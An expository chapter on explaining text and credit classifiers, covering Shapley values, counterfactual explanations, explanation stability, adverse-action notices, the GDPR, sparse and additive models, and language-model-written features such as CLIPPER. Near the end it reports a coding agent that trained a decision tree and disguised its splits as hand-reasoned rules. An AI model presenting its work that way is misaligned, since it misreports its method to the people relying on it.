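By this measure, the absence of "meeting" and "thanks" each raised the score more than the presence of "please" did. The five values add to 1.25, the difference between this email's score of 0.6 and the average score of −0.65. They explain why the email scored higher than average, which is a different question from why it crossed the threshold.

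With a full dictionary, the absent words can make up half of the explanation. The course's sample email contains 45 of the dictionary's 1,899 stems. Suppose every weight were 0.05 in size and every stem occurred in 45/1,899 (2.4%) of emails. Each of the 1,854 absent stems would have a value of only 0.0012 in size, but together they would total 2.2, the same as the 45 present stems. A list of every dictionary word in the email would then have a coverage of 50%.

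Few people would accept the absence of "meeting" as a reason for blocking their email. Programs can avoid giving such reasons by comparing the email with an empty one, as the placeholder method does, instead of an average one. For a linear filter, each word's value is then its contribution to the score, and absent words get zero. Two programs can therefore both compute Shapley values and explain the same verdict differently without either being wrong.

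Zafar and colleagues recommend giving values to sentences instead of words. A text has far fewer sets of sentences to try than sets of words, and the explanations varied less between runs and between copies of a model. People also identified the correct class of a text more accurately with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, and took no longer.

In a linear filter, a sentence's score can be the sum of its words' contributions. Suppose the 63-word email has six sentences. Three contain one heavy word and ten light ones each, and score +0.1 apiece. The other three contain ten light words each, and score −0.3 apiece. The six scores add up to the email's full score of −0.6, and the three largest in magnitude point to the filter's verdict. But a sender who wants to change the wording can't see from these scores that a single word contributes +0.4 to a sentence that scores only +0.1.

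### Counterfactual explanations

In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost proposed explaining a classifier's verdict on a document by a set of words whose removal would change the verdict, where removing only some of them would not. The shortest such set is easy to find for a linear classifier. A program deletes words one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the verdict, until the verdict changes.

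An email usually has many small sets of words whose deletion would reverse the verdict. Suppose ten words contribute +0.3 each and the email's score is 1.0 above the threshold. Deleting any three of them lowers the score by 0.9, which is not enough, but deleting any four lowers it by 1.2. There are 210 ways to choose four words from ten, so the verdict has 210 equally short explanations, and each word appears in 84 of them. If the program shows only one explanation, the sender will think that four of the words were to blame and the other six were harmless.

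Deliveries are harder to explain this way. Getting the 63-word email blocked by deleting words would require removing 21 of its 60 light words, and there are about eight quadrillion ways to choose those 21.

Considering only deletions also leaves out changes the sender might prefer, such as adding "thanks". Some deletions make no sense, since an invoice that doesn't mention payment is useless. The step-by-step search works only if each deletion moves the score. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a similar procedure on decision trees, and it did poorly because removing one word often didn't change the prediction.

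### Testing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. A common test deletes words from an input in the order of importance the explanation gives them, and counts how many deletions it takes to change the verdict. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to several neural networks. For BERT on film reviews, the verdict changed after an average of 10% of the words were deleted in the order given by SHAP, compared with 58% in a random order.

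The same team then replaced the last layers of the trained networks with random numbers. The explanations still beat a random order, and on one set of short reviews SHAP needed only about half as many deletions as a random order did. This isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP, because a network with random last layers still computes something, and a faithful explanation should reflect it. So a good result on the deletion test doesn't show that the highlighted words reflect anything the model learned from its training reviews.

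People often judge an explanation by whether it sounds right, which doesn't show whether it is faithful to the classifier. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) gives the example of a negative film review in which a standard method highlighted neutral words. The paper's own method picked phrases such as "poor story", and the paper presents this as the better explanation. It may be, but if the network relied on the neutral words, the standard method's explanation would be the faithful one, even though it sounds worse.

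Stability is a separate requirement for explanations. Zafar, Donini and their colleagues also trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layers. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same verdict on most texts, and for those texts the researchers compared the top quarter of the words in each explanation. Depending on the model, dataset and method, the overlap was like that of two ten-word lists sharing five to nine words.

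Some instability is unavoidable. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so a feature that matters more to a model ranks higher.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete, so it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The proof is short. Suppose one trained copy of a filter relies more on "dollar" and another relies more on "dollars". A complete ranking must rank one word above the other, say "dollar" above "dollars". A stable ranking must keep that order for both copies, so it is unfaithful to the second.

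Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They train 25 or more copies of a model, average the attributions, and report a tie when the copies don't agree on which feature matters more. The result describes what models of that kind tend to rely on, but it doesn't explain to the sender why one particular copy classified the email as it did.

The theorem is no obstacle for a single filter that stays in use, because ranking its contributions is both faithful and complete. The rankings also stay the same if training involves no chance and the data don't change, as with the course filter. But new training data can change them. In one comparison, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on different 80% samples of the same data, with all other randomness removed, and found 45 unstable pairs of features, compared with 67 when only the random seed varied.

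### Notices from mail services and lenders

People outside research rarely see lists of how much each feature contributed to a classifier's verdict. Gmail shows a short explanation above each message in the spam folder, such as that the message resembles others its filters have caught. This explanation includes no words from the message, and it would be true of almost anything a filter blocks. A more specific reason would also help spammers evade the filter.

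Lenders in the United States have to give more detail. Under the rules as Selbst and Barocas described them in 2018, a lender that turns down an application must state the specific, principal reasons. The regulation rules out answers such as that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score, which is about as informative as Gmail's line. A sample form offers 24 reasons, including "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". Congress wanted the notices to alert people to the decision, teach them how to get a different result, and discourage discrimination.

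The Federal Reserve Board's official guidance said that giving more than four reasons was unlikely to help the applicant. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor had already described a case in which a short list fails. A lender adds up points for eight factors, and an applicant misses the cut-off by one point. One more point on any factor would have changed the decision, so all eight could be principal reasons. A lender that gives only four could choose from 70 equally true lists.

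The choice of reasons also depends on what the lender compares the applicant with, just as Shapley values depend on the average email. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for employment and 20 for existing debts. All applicants average 12 for employment and 30 for debts, while those who only just passed average 25 and 28. Debts are then the main reason under the first comparison (10 points short), and employment is the main reason under the second (15 points short).

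Chance can affect the reasons too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the lender used. Averaging over the models made every top reason stable, but left some kinds of income tied for 12.3% of applicants. The simulation was designed to have correlated features, and results on real credit data were mixed. Records from the lender Lending Club showed no such instability, but on 1,000 German credit records, retrained models differed in whether an applicant's job or having a telephone mattered more.

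Selbst and Barocas think the notices do little against discrimination. Applicants see only their own case, so they can't tell whether the lender refuses one group more often. A lender could also honestly name a factor that is a proxy for race. Similarly, a Nigerian exporter could receive an accurate reason for every blocked invoice and never learn that the spam filter blocks more legitimate mail from Nigeria than from Ireland.

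Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people affected by certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Barocas argue that this information would help Taylor's applicant more than a list of reasons. The lender could explain that it adds up points for eight factors and that the applicant was one point short.

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and scholars were soon arguing over whether it gave people a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had actually used her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so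 neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough. If the company that made the assessment claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

An exact table of 1,899 weights would probably fail this standard, but a counterfactual explanation might pass, even though it could be one of 210 possible ones. The ruling concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't cover most spam verdicts.

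### What a short reason is good for

A short reason can be enough to contest an error. A loan applicant who learns that the lender was "unable to verify income" can send in payslips, whatever the other factors contributed. Similarly, suppose a spam filter gives a weight of −3 to senders the recipient has written to before. It blocks a supplier's email with a score of 1.5 because the recipient's earlier emails to the supplier went out from another account. If the recipient is told "You have never written to this sender", they can correct the error, which lowers the score to −1.5 and delivers the email.

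Short explanations can also alert people to a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, using only 20 images. They showed its verdicts on ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the images had influenced the verdicts, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

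Having many counterfactual explanations helps someone who wants a different result, provided the program reveals them. Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders describe closely related factors as interchangeable instead of ranking them. A filter could do the same for the email with ten words that count equally. "Removing any four of these ten words would get this email delivered" is hardly longer than a list of four words, and it lets the sender keep the words the message needs.

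## Building classifiers from features people can name

The classifier adds up so many contributions that a short explanation has to leave some out. An engineer could instead build the classifier from fewer features, or from features that mean something to a reader, so that the whole sum is short enough to show.

### How a penalty removes words

The simplest way to shorten the sum is to train a sparse model with an absolute penalty. It is easiest to see why this penalty produces zeros, and a squared penalty doesn't, when features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. If c is the weight a feature would get without a penalty and λ is the penalty's strength, training by least squares chooses the weight w that minimizes

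½(w − c)² + λ|w| with an absolute penalty

½(w − c)² + ½λw² with a squared penalty

The absolute penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ and stops there. The squared penalty divides each weight by 1 + λ, which never gives zero. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Weight without a penalty | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

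But small weights can add up. The made-up email with 63 dictionary words passed the filter because sixty words at −0.03 outweighed three at +0.4. An absolute penalty with λ = 0.05 would remove all sixty and reduce the other three to 0.35. The score would rise from −0.6 to +1.05, and the filter would block the email. In a real filter, training would partly compensate by adjusting the constant and the weights of correlated words.

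### Lists of related words

In *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016) tried to replace words with semantic dictionaries, each a list of related words or phrases that the classifier treats as one feature. If a text contains N matches, the feature's value is log(1 + N), so a web page that mentions a piano, a guitar and a cello once each gets log 4 ≈ 1.39 for a list of instruments.

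A person built the lists while labelling web pages about health or music. Whenever the classifier got a training page wrong, the person looked for a concept it was missing and added or extended a list. This took about two hours per topic and produced models with 24 and 27 weights.

The comparable word models were much larger. They still had 6,932 words for health and 6,999 for music after an absolute penalty had removed others with negligible loss of performance. They did much worse when the researchers limited them to as many words as the dictionaries contained (fewer than 200). Jandot and colleagues found the 100 most heavily weighted words easy to interpret, but beyond those, they found the effect of adding or removing a word "very difficult to predict". This was their own impression, which they didn't test on other people.

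The figure of 6,900 words may be too high. With an absolute penalty, at least one best solution has no more non-zero weights than there are training examples, and the main comparison used only 300 training pages. The researchers may have used more pages for the compressed models or stopped the fitting early.

They compared the models mainly by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen page on the topic a higher score than a randomly chosen page on something else. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

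| Features | AUC, health | AUC, music |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Dictionaries | 86.4% | 94.1% |
| Smoothed dictionaries | 95.1% | 96.7% |

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. Only about 4% of the test pages were on each topic, so a program that rejected every page would be 95.7% accurate, compared with 96.5% for the plain health dictionaries.

A plain dictionary counts every match with its word list, whatever the context, so a list of months matches "May I help you". A smoothed dictionary uses a second classifier to estimate, from the surrounding words, how likely the word in each position is to belong to the list. It can ignore "may" in "may or may not" and count a word missing from the list if the context fits.

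Only the smoothed version matched the word models on both topics. The plain dictionary, which a reader can check by looking at the list, was clearly worse on health pages. The smoothed version has equally few weights, but another learned model, with many word statistics of its own, determines what counts as a match, so much of the complexity has moved from the final sum into the features.

### The case for simple models

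Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about things like bail and medical care should rest on models that people can understand directly. The usual alternative is to train an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. Rudin points out that if the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, and otherwise some of the second model's explanations are wrong.

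Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She writes that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when data come as a table of meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models let her team correct the data and build better features, which improved predictions significantly.

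Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS minimizes

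share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of answers contain a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers contain at least one (1 − 0.99^130).

The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence against complex learned models, though. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if its formula were public. The comparison is better evidence against paying for a secret formula. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on these data, and one by her team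 won a prize.

She also argues that such results are likely because finite data often allow many equally accurate models with different weights, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge, but she considers the effort worthwhile when a bad decision could ruin someone's life.

### The pneumonia model

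The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death was both readable and accurate. In the 1990s, researchers decided against using a neural network on patients after a simpler system had learned the same link. They could have corrected that link in the network, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model, which gives each feature a curve instead of one weight:

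score = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j can rise and fall as its feature changes, and each f_jk covers a pair of features. The model had 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. The test set had only about 470 deaths, so the ranking is uncertain, but the readable model did not appear to perform worse than the others.

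In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph, but whether to do so depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022) says the original model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The second task in the paper was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The additive model's AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of the best opaque method. But the model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues didn't try to examine them all. They showed the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients, acknowledging that six terms couldn't fully explain a prediction. They say fewer than 100 terms usually matter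 for one patient, but that could still be more than the 63 words in the email that passed the filter.

### Accuracy from patterns without names

One objection to Rudin is that some accuracy comes from patterns nobody can name. She answers that if a pattern is strong enough to improve an opaque model, an interpretable one might find it too. This is plausible when the pattern involves a few columns of a medical table, but less so for fake hotel reviews, where people did barely better than chance and a classifier that added up weights for thousands of words was nearly 90% accurate. Adding up weights is simple, but reducing them to a few recognisable ideas could lose much of what the classifier learned.

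Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls its existence "contentious". *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 on its data, compared with 0.900 for an additive one. The opaque model would therefore rank 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of cases correctly. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be interpretable outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, so those models had missed some usable patterns.

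The accuracy gap seems to depend on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small tables. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger gaps with high-dimensional data, such as most text. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that matching an opaque model can require a lot of specialist work, so interpretability may take more effort even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Rudin is right that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but her evidence comes mostly from tabular data and gives little reason to expect a spam filter with 20 features to match one with thousands.

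An advantage from unnamed patterns may also be temporary. Lin and colleagues show when a pattern outside the linear model stops being worth learning. Suppose the pattern adds g to the correct prediction in the training data but only a × g after conditions change. A flexible model that still adds g has a squared error of (1 − a)²g² from this source, while a linear model that ignores the pattern has an error of a²g². The linear model therefore does better if a is below one half. At a = 0.4, for example, the errors are 0.36g² and 0.16g². Spammers change their methods often, so the patterns a spam filter has learned could well weaken this much. However, the linear model is the better choice only if its own weights still hold, and those can go out of date too.

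A compromise is to let a simple model decide the easy cases and pass the rest to an opaque one. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes such hybrids, which become more accurate but less interpretable as they pass on more cases. In a spam filter, the senders of borderline emails would get no readable reason for the decision, though they may be the most likely to want one.

### Features written by a language model

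Building semantic dictionaries takes a person hours, but a language model can propose features in seconds. In October 2026, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested a way of improving such proposals step by step:

1. A language model reads labelled examples and writes ten yes-or-no features in plain English.
2. The same model decides for every training example which of the ten apply.
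3. A logistic regression learns weights for the answers.
4. The program reports the mistakes, how often each feature applied to each class, and how much accuracy changed when it left each feature out.
5. The language model keeps the useful features and replaces others. The new set survives only if it predicts better.

The program ran for 15 rounds. It used 500 examples for each task, 100 of them for testing, and the table shows the average accuracy over three different splits. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was small and fairly old by then.

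| | News topics | Emotions | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| Ten features, first attempt | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Ten features, evolved | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Language model deciding alone | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

The 18-point gap on credit risk is far too large to be chance, but gaps of two or three points could be. On news, the unaided language model was clearly better. It had already learned what "sports" and "business" mean, and ten yes-or-no answers left out much of the information in a story.

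The credit result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would also achieve 50.7%. The unaided model classified about 80% of applicants as risky, although only half were. Butler and colleagues present finding this bias as a benefit of readable features, but anyone could find it by counting the model's predictions.

The credit data are also the ones from the FICO contest, and ordinary methods do about as well on them as the evolved features do. In the other October paper, whose tests differed in detail, several standard learners were 67% to 69% accurate after training on 250 examples. Most of the evolved features are thresholds such as "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15", which a program can check without a language model.

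### Rules that run without a language model

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) have a language model write rules as short computer programs. Their system, CLIPPER, classifies new texts without using the language model.

CLIPPER adds one rule at a time. It shows the language model up to 100 training examples and asks for a rule that picks out one class, say spam. It then runs the rule on all the training examples, each of which has an importance, and gives the rule the weight

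½ ln(p / q)

where p is the total importance of the spam that the rule matches and q is that of the legitimate mail it matches. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If p is 0.08 and q is 0.005, the weight is ½ ln 16 = 1.39. CLIPPER then divides the importance of the matched spam by 4 and multiplies that of the matched legitimate mail by 4, so both totals become 0.02. Repeating the same rule would now gain nothing, and the next one has to find something else. The final score is a constant plus the weights of all the rules that match, so CLIPPER is a linear classifier whose features are rules.

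Kumar and colleagues tested it on two collections of spam. The table gives error rates after training on 50 and 750 examples. SLIPPER is an older program that finds rules by systematic search, and the decision tree uses word counts.

| | Text messages, 50 | Text messages, 750 | YouTube comments, 50 | YouTube comments, 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 8.4% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| SLIPPER | 11.9% | 3.7% | 26.7% | 34.0% |
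| Decision tree | 12.5% | 6.1% | 18.0% | 6.6% |

CLIPPER did well on text messages, but on YouTube comments the tree overtook it. SLIPPER got worse with more comments, so beating it there is only weak evidence for CLIPPER. The text experiments compared CLIPPER only with other rule and tree learners, not with an ordinary sum of word weights or a large neural network.

Part of CLIPPER's success comes from what the language model learned in training. Replacing the names of columns and categories in eight tables with meaningless codes raised the average error from 22.7% to 23.8%. The public test sets may also have been in the training data, which could have helped. But CLIPPER also had the lowest error on economics abstracts whose labels appeared after that training ended.

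On tabular datasets, CLIPPER typically produced about 5 to 14 rules. Kumar and colleagues consider this few enough for a person to inspect, but they note that one rule can contain several operations. They didn't test whether people could predict the classifier's outputs. In the user tests of small models, people could follow a two-feature price model and still accept a badly wrong price.

A readable rule can also hide how it was found. Kumar and colleagues asked general-purpose coding agents to write a classifier by studying examples. An agent using a model called Sol installed standard machine-learning software in 10 of its 24 runs. In one of these, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into ordinary if-then rules, which looked like the product of reasoning about the data.

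### Whether a feature measures what its name says

A word feature always measures what it is named for, but telling a sender that "our" counted against them explains little. "The message creates false urgency" would be a much better reason, if it were true. But when a language model determines whether that feature applies, people can read the feature's weight without being able to see the judgment behind it. A supplier whose invoice really is due tomorrow can see that false urgency added 1.5 to the score, but not why the model labeled the urgency false.

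Butler and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated language model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and that its answers need separate testing. They also told the model to avoid features that require subjective judgment, which would rule out "false urgency". But the final feature set for emotions included "rhetorical question structure without interrogative intent", which takes judgment to identify.

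A feature's name can mislead even when the measurement is exact. One evolved credit feature is "Months Since Last Illegal Trade between 0 and 12", with the comment "recent illegal-trade activity". In credit reports, a "trade" is an account such as a loan or credit card, and "illegal" here almost certainly means that a payment was late. The program applies the threshold correctly, but an applicant given this as the reason for a decision would think the lender was accusing them of a crime.

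To check a feature like "false urgency", an engineer should first write down what it covers, including hard cases such as genuine deadlines. At least two people should then label a sample of emails without seeing the filter's results or each other's answers. If they often disagree, the definition needs revising before anyone can judge whether the language model applies it correctly.

Next, the engineer should compare the language model's answers with the agreed labels, separately for spam and legitimate mail. Suppose the sample has 500 emails of each kind.

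| | Emails | Language model answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with false urgency | 200 | 190 |
| Spam without it | 300 | 90 |
| Legitimate mail with false urgency | 20 | 10 |
| Legitimate mail without it | 480 | 10 |

The language model agrees with the human labels on 88% of the emails, but among emails without false urgency, it answers yes for 30% of the spam and only 2% of the legitimate mail. It seems to be reacting to something else about spam, so the feature partly encodes whether an email is spam, which is what the filter is supposed to decide. Testing the filter's accuracy would not expose this, because the mistakes make the feature more predictive. Naive Bayes would give the feature a weight of 2.77 with the human labels and 3.42 with the language model's answers. Butler and colleagues' method asks for all ten answers in one reply, so the model's answer to one question could also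 influence the others.

Another way to test a feature is to edit the emails. Changing "reply within the hour or lose your account" to "reply when convenient" should turn the feature off. Correcting the spelling or moving the sender from Lagos to Dublin should leave it unchanged. If either of these last two edits changes it, the feature is partly measuring something its name doesn't mention, and giving it to a sender as a reason would mislead them.

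Borderline cases deserve the most attention. Jandot and colleagues ranked occurrences of "may" by how likely each was to be the month, according to their context model. Dates were at the top, and phrases like "as you may, or may not have noticed" began less than a tenth of the way down. A person reading such a list can see where the model goes wrong and move the threshold.

Rules written as code are easier to check, because a reader can look for mistakes in the rule itself. One of CLIPPER's rules for medical notes records a patient as female if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". A reader can easily see that this would fail on a note about a man that mentions a woman in his family. Finding the same mistake in a language model's answers would require such a note in the test sample.
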